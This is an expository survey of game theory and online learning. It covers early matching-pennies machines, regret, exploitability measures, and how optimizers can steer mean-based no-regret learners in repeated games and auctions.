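# How Learning Algorithms Are Exploited in Games with Several Players, and What Game Theory Can Guarantee

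## Games, learning rules and the meaning of exploitability

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Many participants are now computer programs that set prices, bid in auctions or play poker. Many of these programs learn, meaning that they use a rule to choose their next action based on past play. Learning lets a program do well against opponents its designers never met, but it also makes the program's actions follow a pattern, and an opponent who works out the rule can profit from it. How large that profit can be, and what a player can do beforehand to limit it, depend on the kind of game. Both questions are easier to answer for two players with exactly opposed interests than for nearly any other game.

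In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a very small example, a relay machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. In this game, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment; one wins a penny if the coins match, the other if they differ. According to his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, the work had a commercial motive, because a computer that adjusts to a changing environment might suit a telephone industry whose customers' needs keep changing.

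*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine worked. The machine sorted each play into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. Each situation had a counter from −3 to +3, which went up by one whenever repeating would have won and down by one whenever changing would have won. After two wins in a row in a given situation, the machine followed that situation's counter. After one win in two, it followed the counter three times out of four, and after two losses it chose at random.

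The mathematician Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations but described them from the opponent's side. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine bet on the same thing again, and otherwise it played at random, according to Shannon's memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). The two machines played several thousand games, connected through an umpire machine, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

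Breazu and colleagues rewrote Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines in software and ran ten games of 200 plays between them. Shannon's design won all ten, by 1,128 plays to 872 in total, which is more than five standard deviations from an even split. Hagelbarger's design led in three of the ten games after the first 50 plays, because neither program had enough data yet to predict anything. A third program, which looked for longer repeated patterns in the whole history, beat Shannon's design by an average of 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 plays. Programs can exploit people in this game too. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes one that models its opponent and beat 27 of 30 human volunteers.

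Hagelbarger's rules have this weakness because the counters depend only on plays that both sides have seen, so an opponent could keep a copy of them. After the machine had won twice in some situation, that opponent would know its next move there for certain, unless the counter stood at zero. A player who flipped a coin each time would have broken even with every machine described here in the long run, but could not have expected to beat any of them.

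### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Formally, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations of actions, weighted by the probability of each combination. In games with several moves and hidden information, like poker, a strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every situation the player can tell apart from the others.

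A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one (Ganzfried, 2026, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*). A player's security level, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do.

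Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. With two players, one gains exactly what the other loses. (If the total is some other constant, as when two firms split a fixed market, subtracting the constant turns the game into a zero-sum one and changes nothing about how to play it.) In a variable-sum game, which many authors call general-sum, the total depends on the outcome, and the players can gain together or lose together. Here is one, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

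| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row earns more by playing up than down, whatever Column does. Column's best response to up is left, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, which pays each player 1. Row can guarantee itself 1 by playing up, but Column can guarantee itself only 0.5, by playing left and right with equal probability. The equilibrium pays Column twice this guaranteed payoff, called its security level, but only while Row keeps playing up.

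Now suppose that Row can commit in advance to a mixed strategy, and that Column sees the commitment and best-responds. If Row commits to playing up with probability just under one half, Column's best response is right. Row then earns almost 2.5 and Column about 0.5. A player's Stackelberg value is the most that player can earn by committing to one fixed mixed strategy to which the other best-responds. In this game, Row's Stackelberg value is 2.5. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) use the Stackelberg value as the benchmark for repeated games between an optimizer and a learner. The learner chooses its actions with an algorithm that takes past play as input. The optimizer knows or infers how the learner learns, and plans accordingly. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is never below what it earns in a Nash equilibrium and is often above it.

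Commitment brings no such bonus in a two-player zero-sum game, and the reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$. Then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

On the left, player 1 fixes a mix first and player 2 replies knowing it. On the right, the order is reversed. With unmixed actions, the second mover has an advantage, because whoever announces "heads" in matching pennies loses the penny. When the players may mix, the advantage disappears, and both orders give the same number $v$, the value of the game. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, one player has a strategy that caps its expected loss at the value even against an opponent who knows the strategy, and the other has a strategy that forces at least that loss. The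 two security levels are thus $v$ and $-v$, and the equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that secure them.

This protection is strong because it requires no knowledge of the opponent, but it is purely defensive. In matching pennies, the even mix secures the value of 0, and it earns only 0 even against an opponent who always shows heads. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) observe in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that avoiding a loss in this game is easy, but recognizing that the opponent's moves are not random, and that there is therefore money to win, can be arbitrarily hard. The protection is also limited to two players, because the equality above can fail when there is a third.

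### Learning from past payoffs

A player who hopes to win more than the game's value has to learn something about the opponent. The standard algorithm for this is multiplicative weights. The learner gives each action a weight, starting at 1. After every round, it multiplies each action's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the payoff the action earned or would have earned in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight.

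For example, a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 chooses between two actions, one that pays 1 every round and one that pays 0. It starts at even odds. After one round the weights are 1.65 and 1, and it plays the better action with probability 0.62. After two rounds the probability is 0.73. After three rounds the weights are 4.48 and 1, and the probability is 4.48/5.48, or 0.82. If the payoffs then switch places for three rounds, both weights end at 4.48 and the learner is back at even odds, because its probabilities depend only on each action's total payoff, whatever order the payoffs came in.

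An opponent who knows the payoffs and the learning rate can do this arithmetic too. Deng and colleagues class multiplicative weights among the mean-based algorithms, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. They note that these totals are essentially enough to predict such a learner's next move. The opponent's actions help determine the totals, which is how an optimizer can steer a learner.

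So why would anyone use such a predictable rule? Because it comes with a guarantee about regret. External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the single best fixed action throughout. If $a^t$ is the learner's action in round $t$ and $o^t$ stands for the actions of everyone else, then over $T$ rounds it is

$$R^{\text{ext}}(T)=\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(b,o^t)-u(a^t,o^t)\right].$$

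A no-regret algorithm is one whose expected external regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponents do. Multiplicative weights qualifies if the learning rate suits the number of rounds. The lecture notes from Princeton University give the error per round as of order $\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ for $n$ actions and $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds, while adding actions increases it only slightly. External regret compares the learner's payoff with what another action would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves, although an opponent who reacts to the learner would not have produced the same sequence.

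In a two-player zero-sum game this gap in the definition does little harm. Whatever mixture of actions the opponent has played over the whole match, some fixed action earns at least the value against it. A learner with vanishing regret does almost as well as that action, so its average payoff falls below the value by at most a vanishing amount, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm. (It follows that Hagelbarger's machine did not have this guarantee. A loss of 55 to 45 is 0.1 pennies a play, while the better of "always heads" and "always tails" never does worse than break even, so the machine's regret was at least 0.1 a play for several thousand games.)

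Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used the same reasoning to give a simple proof of the minimax theorem. Roughly, suppose player 1 learns by multiplicative weights and player 2 best-responds to player 1's current mix in every round. Because player 1 reveals its mix first, its expected payoff in each round is at most the max-min value. But player 1's regret vanishes, so its average payoff is nearly that of the best reply to player 2's average mix, which is at least the min-max value. Hence min-max exceeds max-min by at most an error that shrinks to zero. The opposite inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage.

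Outside zero-sum games, low external regret is a weaker comfort, and a stricter measure becomes important. Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it played that action, with another of its choice:

$$R^{\text{sw}}(T)=\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(\phi(a^t),o^t)-u(a^t,o^t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. External regret is the special case in which every action gets the same replacement.

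External regret and swap regret can differ a great deal. Suppose a learner plays 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, against an opponent who plays rock ten times, then paper ten times, then scissors ten times. The learner plays paper against rock, rock against paper and scissors against scissors. It wins ten rounds, loses ten and ties ten, for a total of 0. Any fixed action would also have totalled 0, so its external regret is 0. But the opponent played paper every time the learner played rock, so replacing rock with scissors would have gained 20. Replacing scissors with rock would have gained another 10, so the swap regret is 30. If a learner has low swap regret, then in the rounds where it played any given action, no other single action would have done much better.

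Each kind of regret corresponds to a kind of equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player, once told its own action, gains by switching to another. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go because the other driver sees red. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a fixed action before being told its own. Deng and colleagues summarize the classical results. If all players keep their swap regret low, the pattern of play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, and if they keep only their external regret low, it approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players keep their external regret low, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

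That last result is part of the case for self-play, which means training a system by letting it play against current or older copies of itself. In the system described in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), candidate programs compete against a fixed opponent until progress levels off. The best program is then frozen and becomes the fixed opponent for the next stage. Self-play supplies unlimited opponents of about the right strength, and it has worked extremely well in chess and Go.

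The result concerns averages over time, but the latest version of a strategy may never settle. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) gives a minimal example in which one player picks a number $x$, the other picks $y$, and the payoff to one of them is $xy$. At equilibrium, both numbers are zero. If the players adjust their numbers simultaneously, each in the direction that currently increases its own payoff, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely, because whenever one player's number changes sign, the other has to relearn its reply. Li and colleagues remark that the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and Go, cannot minimize exploitability in games with hidden information, like poker.

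### What exploitability measures

Exploitability has an exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games. It is how far a strategy's worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. For a strategy $x$ of player 1,

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y).$$

In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. Suppose a player uses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins with probability 0.5, loses with probability 0.25 and ties otherwise, and so earns 0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock earns the opponent 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these payoffs, so the opponent can't do better than 0.25, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and mixing all three evenly has an exploitability of 0.

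A player with zero exploitability is not necessarily good at winning. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) therefore score programs separately on exploitability and on average returns against 43 tournament entries, some of them deliberately weak. Several of the learning methods they tried found good counter-strategies to many of these entries but still lost to the best ones.

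With more than two players, or with payoffs whose total varies, there is no single value from which to measure a shortfall. Researchers instead measure the gain $\delta_i$ that each player $i$ could make by deviating alone from a given set of strategies. The sum of the $\delta_i$ over all players is called NashConv, and it is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, NashConv equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, but it does not identify which player is exploitable. For example, suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock while the other mixes evenly. The rock player gains nothing by deviating, because every action earns 0 against an even mix, but the even mixer could gain 1 by switching to paper. NashConv is therefore 1 and comes entirely from the even mixer's possible gain, although only the rock player is exploitable.

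Papers define exploitability differently, so their published numbers can't be compared without checking the definitions. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library of games, divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, as does *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020). Martin and Sandholm use the word for the undivided sum. Ganzfried uses it for the largest single gain, as does *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If three players could gain 0.3, 0 and 0 by deviating, these conventions give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively; if each player could gain 0.3, they give 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. All three conventions consider deviations by only one player at a time, so a NashConv of zero does not guarantee anything about what happens to a player when two others change their strategies together.

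Learning rules are also called "exploitable", usually in yet another sense. A learning algorithm is manipulable if an optimizer earns more against it by changing its play over time than by playing any fixed mixed strategy. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite property for one or more learners: whatever the optimizer's payoff function, adapting over time earns it no more per round in the long run than its best fixed mixed strategy. The paper's motivating example is an online marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms. The marketplace's owner sees far more data than any seller and can design rules to take some of the sellers' profits, and the sellers may not even know how the owner makes its money. If the sellers' algorithms are not manipulable, the owner may as well keep to one policy, and the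 sellers face a much simpler problem.

Manipulability and worst-case loss are separate properties, and a learner can do well on one and badly on the other. An algorithm that always plays rock is not manipulable, since the optimizer can do no better than play paper every round, but it is as exploitable as a rock-paper-scissors player can be. Multiplicative weights has an average loss that vanishes in zero-sum games, yet an optimizer can manipulate it in some variable-sum games. Manipulation does not always hurt the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) describes the optimizer's extra gain as often harming the learner, but also cites a result on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner runs a manipulable algorithm. This could not happen in a zero-sum game. In a variable-sum game, evidence that the optimizer profits from the learning rule is therefore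 not enough to show that the learner loses by it.

### Attacks found by search

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response, which means going through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has around $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$, too many for an exact computation. Instead, one can freeze the strategy under test and train an opponent against it. The game then becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, to which standard reinforcement learning applies.

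The trained opponent's expected winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is the maximum over all possible opponents and a better one may exist. The bound can be loose even against very simple play. Timbers and colleagues tested their method in a simplified no-limit hold'em against deliberately foolish strategies whose exact NashConv is known. Against a player that always calls, the learned attack found 1.61 big blinds a game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while the true figure is 2.33. Local best response, an older method with built-in poker knowledge, found 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attack found 8.71 of a possible 8.80, and local best response found only 5.69. Since every attack gives a valid lower bound, it makes sense to run several and keep the highest result.

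Researchers also usually estimate an attack's winnings from a limited number of games, and a lucky sample can overstate them. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that its approximate NashConv relies on deviations found with limited training and on a limited number of simulated runs, so a low score does not certify that the strategies are near an equilibrium. The paper uses the score only as a rule of thumb, giving the original strategies up to 25% more training when it exceeds 0.05. A successful attack establishes that a weakness exists if it is repeated often enough to rule out luck, but a failed attack shows only that one search with one budget found nothing.

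Match results are even weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. Its NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per player, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that acts at random. Yet it lost by only 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium strategy, a result that on its own would suggest a mediocre player. The near-equilibrium strategy was not designed to exploit this agent's particular mistakes, so it won only a fraction of what a best response would have won.

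Losing to a stronger player and being exploited are different things, although the formula does not separate them. Any expected payoff below the value counts towards exploitability, whoever the opponent is. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns, though the first is clearly better. They suggest considering how hard the winning attack is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training it takes. The attacker's results against other opponents also help distinguish exploitation from losing to a stronger player. A player who always chooses paper beats the (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) mix by an average of 0.25 a round but loses every round to a player who always chooses scissors, who in turn loses to the mix by an average of 0.25 a round. Always choosing paper is a poor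 strategy in general, and it beats the mix only because the mix plays rock too often.

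## How an opponent steers an algorithm that learns from past payoffs

The attacks described so far target a strategy that has stopped changing. When a learner is still adapting, an optimizer can also accept poor payoffs for a while to steer it into a pattern of play, and then exploit that pattern.

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can secure roughly its Stackelberg value against any no-regret algorithm. This value is the most it could earn by committing to one fixed mix of actions. In several kinds of game it can get no more than that, but in others it can get much more against a common class of algorithms.

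### Securing the Stackelberg value

For the first result, the optimizer needs only a fixed mixed strategy. In the two-by-two game from the introduction, Row earns 1 at the Nash equilibrium and has a Stackelberg value of 2.5. Suppose Row is the optimizer and plays up with probability 0.45 in every round. Column then expects 0.55 from right and 0.45 from left, so it loses 0.1 each time it plays left, and a no-regret learner can't do that often. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the regret of multiplicative weights at $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ per round for $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. With two actions and a million rounds, total regret is at most about 1,665. At 0.1 per round, Column therefore plays left in at most 16,650 rounds, less than 2% of them, and Row averages at least 2.41.

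Row could play up with a probability closer to one half and earn nearly 2.5 a round once Column has learned. But the margin between Column's two actions would then shrink, and Column could take longer to learn. In the general proof by Deng and colleagues, the optimizer also tilts its Stackelberg mix slightly, so that the response it wants becomes the learner's best action by a clear margin. To ensure that such a tilt exists, they assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, which is an action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The optimizer has to know the learner's payoffs, but not which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

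Column ends up with about 0.55 a round in this example, instead of the 1 it would get at the Nash equilibrium. It gets less because it best-responds to its opponent's observed mix of actions, and any algorithm that learns to best-respond this way loses the same amount.

In a constant-sum game the optimizer can't improve on this, because a no-regret learner secures nearly the value of the game for itself.

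The same limit holds in every game if the learner has no swap regret. Over the rounds where the learner played some action $b$, the optimizer's moves average out to a mixed strategy, and low swap regret means that $b$ was nearly a best response to it. So in those rounds the optimizer earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mixed strategy and getting $b$ in reply. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most that such a commitment can earn, so the optimizer's average payoff over all rounds can't exceed it either.

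A learner with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret algorithm. It could have changed its play in only three ways: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or swapping the two. Swapping would have gained the sum of what the other two changes would have gained, because each of those alters only the rounds in which the learner played the other action. So if neither fixed action would have gained much, swapping wouldn't have either. Row therefore can't steer Column into giving Row more than 2.5 a round in the long run.

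### A game in which steering pays

This argument fails with three actions, as Deng and colleagues showed for mean-based algorithms, which Braverman, Mao and colleagues had defined in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018). Over $T$ rounds, an algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever an action's total past payoff is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, it plays that action with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The class includes multiplicative weights and common variants of EXP3, a related algorithm for learners who see only the payoff of the action they played.

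Here is the game, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell. The learner's payoff for Left against Top is 0.1 here, but in the original proof it is a small number that depends on $\gamma$.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of -2 each round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

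Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned if played in every round so far, and always plays the action with the highest total, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's totals change as follows.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
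|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

During the first 500 rounds the learner plays Left and earns 50, while the optimizer earns nothing. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose 1 a round, but its lead of 50 keeps the learner there for another 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right. Mid would now earn it 1 a round, but Mid's total is still so low from the 500 points it lost while the optimizer was playing Top that it needs the rest of the game to recover. For the remaining 450 rounds the optimizer earns 2 a round, 900 in all. That averages 0.9 a round over the whole game, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

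The learner earns 50 in the first phase, loses 50 in the next 50 rounds and earns 0 after that, for a total of 0. Its best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its external regret is 0. Its swap regret is 450, because replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, and replacing Left would have gained nothing.

A real algorithm switches less sharply than this idealized learner. Against multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, the same plan earns the optimizer about 730 instead of 900, mainly because the learner occasionally plays Right in the early rounds, and the optimizer loses 2 each time. The learner's total payoff is about −5.

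The optimizer gained 900, but the learner did not clearly lose a matching amount. The learner can guarantee itself 0 a round by always playing Right, and it can't guarantee more, since an optimizer who mixes Top and Bottom evenly holds every action to 0 or less. It finished with exactly 0. The 450 points of swap regret are gains it would have made against this particular sequence of moves, but an optimizer who expected Mid would not have played Bottom. A learner without swap regret could have expected between 0 and 0.1 a round from this optimizer, who would have been indifferent between the even mix and always playing Top. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) likewise finds that the learner's regret in this game grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and concludes that these algorithms are more predictable than others but not necessarily exploitable.

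### The learner's totals as a state to control

Because a mean-based learner's running totals almost entirely determine its next move, Deng and colleagues treat them as the coordinates of a point that the optimizer moves. In the three-action game, each round of Top adds (0.1, −1, 0) to the totals and each round of Bottom adds (−1, 1, 0). The space divides into regions, one for each of the learner's actions, according to which total is highest. The optimizer must choose a route that keeps the point for as long as possible in regions where the action with the highest total gives the optimizer a high payoff.

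Several features simplify the search for a route. Only the differences between totals affect the learner, so with $N$ actions the space has $N-1$ dimensions. The optimizer can replace consecutive moves within one region with a single mixed move that has the same result, so it only has to choose where to cross the boundaries. Doubling the length of every phase doubles the total payoff, so the problem has no natural scale. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan either has at most $N$ steps or repeats a loop of at most $N$ steps, which may grow with each repetition. They left open how to find such a plan.

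In the three-action game, the optimizer also has to plan for the right number of rounds. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would almost at once have the highest total, so the learner would switch to it and the optimizer would lose 2 a round. To start the trick again, the optimizer would have to raise Left's total from −450 to 0, which takes 4,500 rounds of Top. The learner would play Right during those rounds, and the optimizer would again lose 2 a round. An optimizer that expects a longer game should lengthen both phases in proportion.

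A standard construction of a learner without swap regret, by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy weights a round's payoffs by the probability that the learner played that copy's action in that round. In the game above, the copy for Right would give little weight to the 500 rounds of Top, because the learner was playing Left then. Most of the weight would fall on rounds in which Mid's payoff was 1 and Right's was 0, so the copy would soon switch to Mid, and the optimizer would earn −2 instead of 2.

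This protection slows learning. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) gives the construction a swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ over $T$ rounds with $N$ actions, while ordinary algorithms have external regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. With 100 actions, the swap regret is ten times the external regret, so the learner needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round.

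Mansour and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm suffers swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value in total. They build the game around the algorithm's mistakes and give the optimizer $2^N$ actions, so the theorem doesn't imply that the algorithm is vulnerable in any particular game people actually play. But a designer who doesn't know what game the algorithm will face can't rule out steering without ruling out swap regret.

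### Auctions and private information

The first study of steering is also the clearest example of how much a learner can lose. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round, and only the buyer knows it. If the buyer plans ahead, the seller can do no better than to post the best fixed price every round, which usually leaves the buyer some profit. But the seller can take almost the full value of every item from a mean-based buyer by changing the auction over time. Braverman and colleagues also found a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price.

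An opponent can sometimes gain more from a learner that has private information. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two bidders competing for an item, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. This format is now common in online advertising, and mean-based algorithms are natural bidding tools for it. If the learner's value for the item is fixed and publicly known, the other bidder can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, whichever mean-based algorithm the learner uses. If the learner's value is private and varies from round to round, there are auctions in which the other bidder earns significantly more than its Stackelberg value.

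A learner with private information also has a harder time protecting itself. Running a separate algorithm without swap regret for each possible value of the item is not enough, because Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which an optimizer still beats this learner by a fixed amount per round. The optimizer can't see the learner's value and has to use the same move against all of them, so the outcome depends on the learner's whole plan, which assigns an action to every possible value. Mansour and colleagues therefore define polytope swap regret, a stricter measure that considers replacing whole plans. Keeping this regret low is enough to hold the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, and Rubinstein and Zhao proved that it is also necessary if no possible value is vanishingly rare.

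With 10 actions and 5 possible values there are 100,000 plans, and the general algorithm of Mansour and colleagues takes time that grows with this number. They conjecture that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Auctions have special structure that can make the problem easier. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) mentions a concurrent result for a single bidder in repeated first-price auctions. Any no-regret algorithm that learns from gradients resists steering if the bidder's choice is expressed in terms of quantiles of its value. The gradients indicate how small changes in the bidding rule would affect the bidder's payoff.

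### An algorithm as a menu

Learning algorithms are hard to compare directly because each is a rule for responding to every possible history. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* instead represents each algorithm by the set of results it makes possible. A long match can be summarized by a list of how often each pair of actions occurred, which determines both players' average payoffs. An algorithm's menu is the set of all such lists that an optimizer can bring about in the long run, along with the averages of those lists. A learner that commits to an algorithm in effect lets the optimizer pick its favourite item from the menu.

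In the three-action game, the optimizer picked a menu item in which the players choose Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5%, and Bottom and Right in 45%. A learner with no swap regret cannot have this item on its menu, because the learner plays Right only when the optimizer plays Bottom, and in those rounds Mid would have given it a higher payoff.

An algorithm's menu must be a closed, convex set of results. For every mix the optimizer might play forever, the menu must include at least one result in which the learner gives some reply to that mix. All algorithms without swap regret have the same menu, which consists of mixes paired with best responses to them, and the averages of such pairs. An optimizer therefore has no long-run reason to prefer facing one of these algorithms over another. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains all of these results and others.

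The additional items can help or hurt the learner, depending on what the optimizer wants. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it gives the learner at least as high a payoff against every optimizer and a substantially higher payoff against at least one. In some games another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights, but no algorithm ever dominates an algorithm without swap regret. However, infinitely many algorithms are undominated, and the one that dominates multiplicative weights often has swap regret itself.

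A learner that knows something about the optimizer can design its menu accordingly. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume the learner knows which payoff functions the optimizer might have and how likely each one is. They show how to compute the learner's best no-regret algorithm efficiently. This algorithm offers each type of optimizer a particular pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the optimizer departs from that pattern. If the algorithm doesn't have to be no-regret, the known methods for finding the best one take time exponential in the size of the game or the number of types, whichever is smaller. Collina and colleagues have since extended menus to two or more learners at once.

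### What limits the optimizer

An optimizer can find the two-phase plan above by hand, but finding a good plan in a large game can be much harder. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied an optimizer who knows all the payoffs and faces multiplicative weights with a known learning rate. They proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, finding a short tour through a set of cities, into a game against such a learner.

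*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to all mean-based learners whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. The result holds even if the optimizer can mix its actions. In the paper's construction, the optimizer has to spend rounds making one of the learner's actions attractive before it can profit from that action. Some of these preparations conflict, and combining them leads the learner to play "alarm" actions that limit the optimizer's reward. Choosing the best compatible set of preparations is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected.

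These theorems give the learner little protection. They concern the worst games in a family whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. They also rule out only efficient ways to find a nearly optimal plan, and a crude plan may still be very profitable. Assos and colleagues list several cases where efficient methods exist, including games with two actions per player, learners with short memories, and certain auctions and contracts.

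The optimizer has the least to gain in zero-sum games, which are also the easiest to plan for. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimizer who best-responds to the learner's current mix in each round gets within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total. The remaining gains come from the learner's slowness. With a learning rate $\eta$, an optimizer can gain an amount of order $1/\eta$ while the learner gradually abandons its bad actions, and in games such as rock-paper-scissors it can gain an amount of order $\eta T$ by exploiting the learner's delayed reaction to changes. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$, both are of order 100, or roughly 0.01 a round. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) treats such gains, which grow more slowly than the number of rounds, as a persistent loss from learning over any finite period. The learner still loses these amounts over 10,000 rounds,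 even though they vanish in the averages that most theorems describe.

The optimizer may not know the learner's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) for this case. Mean-based learners are the easiest to steer with full information, but in some games an optimizer without it needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of its own actions to get close to its Stackelberg value against a certain mean-based learner. Against a learner without swap regret, the number grows only polynomially. A likely reason is that a mean-based learner weighs its whole history. When the optimizer tries a new mix of actions to see how the learner responds, the new payoffs have to outweigh the old ones before the response changes, so each test may have to last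 longer than the one before.

Advice, such as a machine-learning model's predictions of the learner's behaviour or payoffs, might close this gap. Handina and colleagues find that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner reduces the required number of rounds from exponential to polynomial. Advice that might be wrong is much less useful. An optimizer would ideally earn nearly its Stackelberg value when the advice is good and still have no regret when it is bad. In games with two actions per player, it can do this by playing mixes on either side of the recommended one and checking that the learner responds differently to them. But Handina and colleagues prove that, in general, no method achieves both aims against every no-regret learner. In some games, checking the advice takes about as many rounds as working out the strategy without it.

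### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

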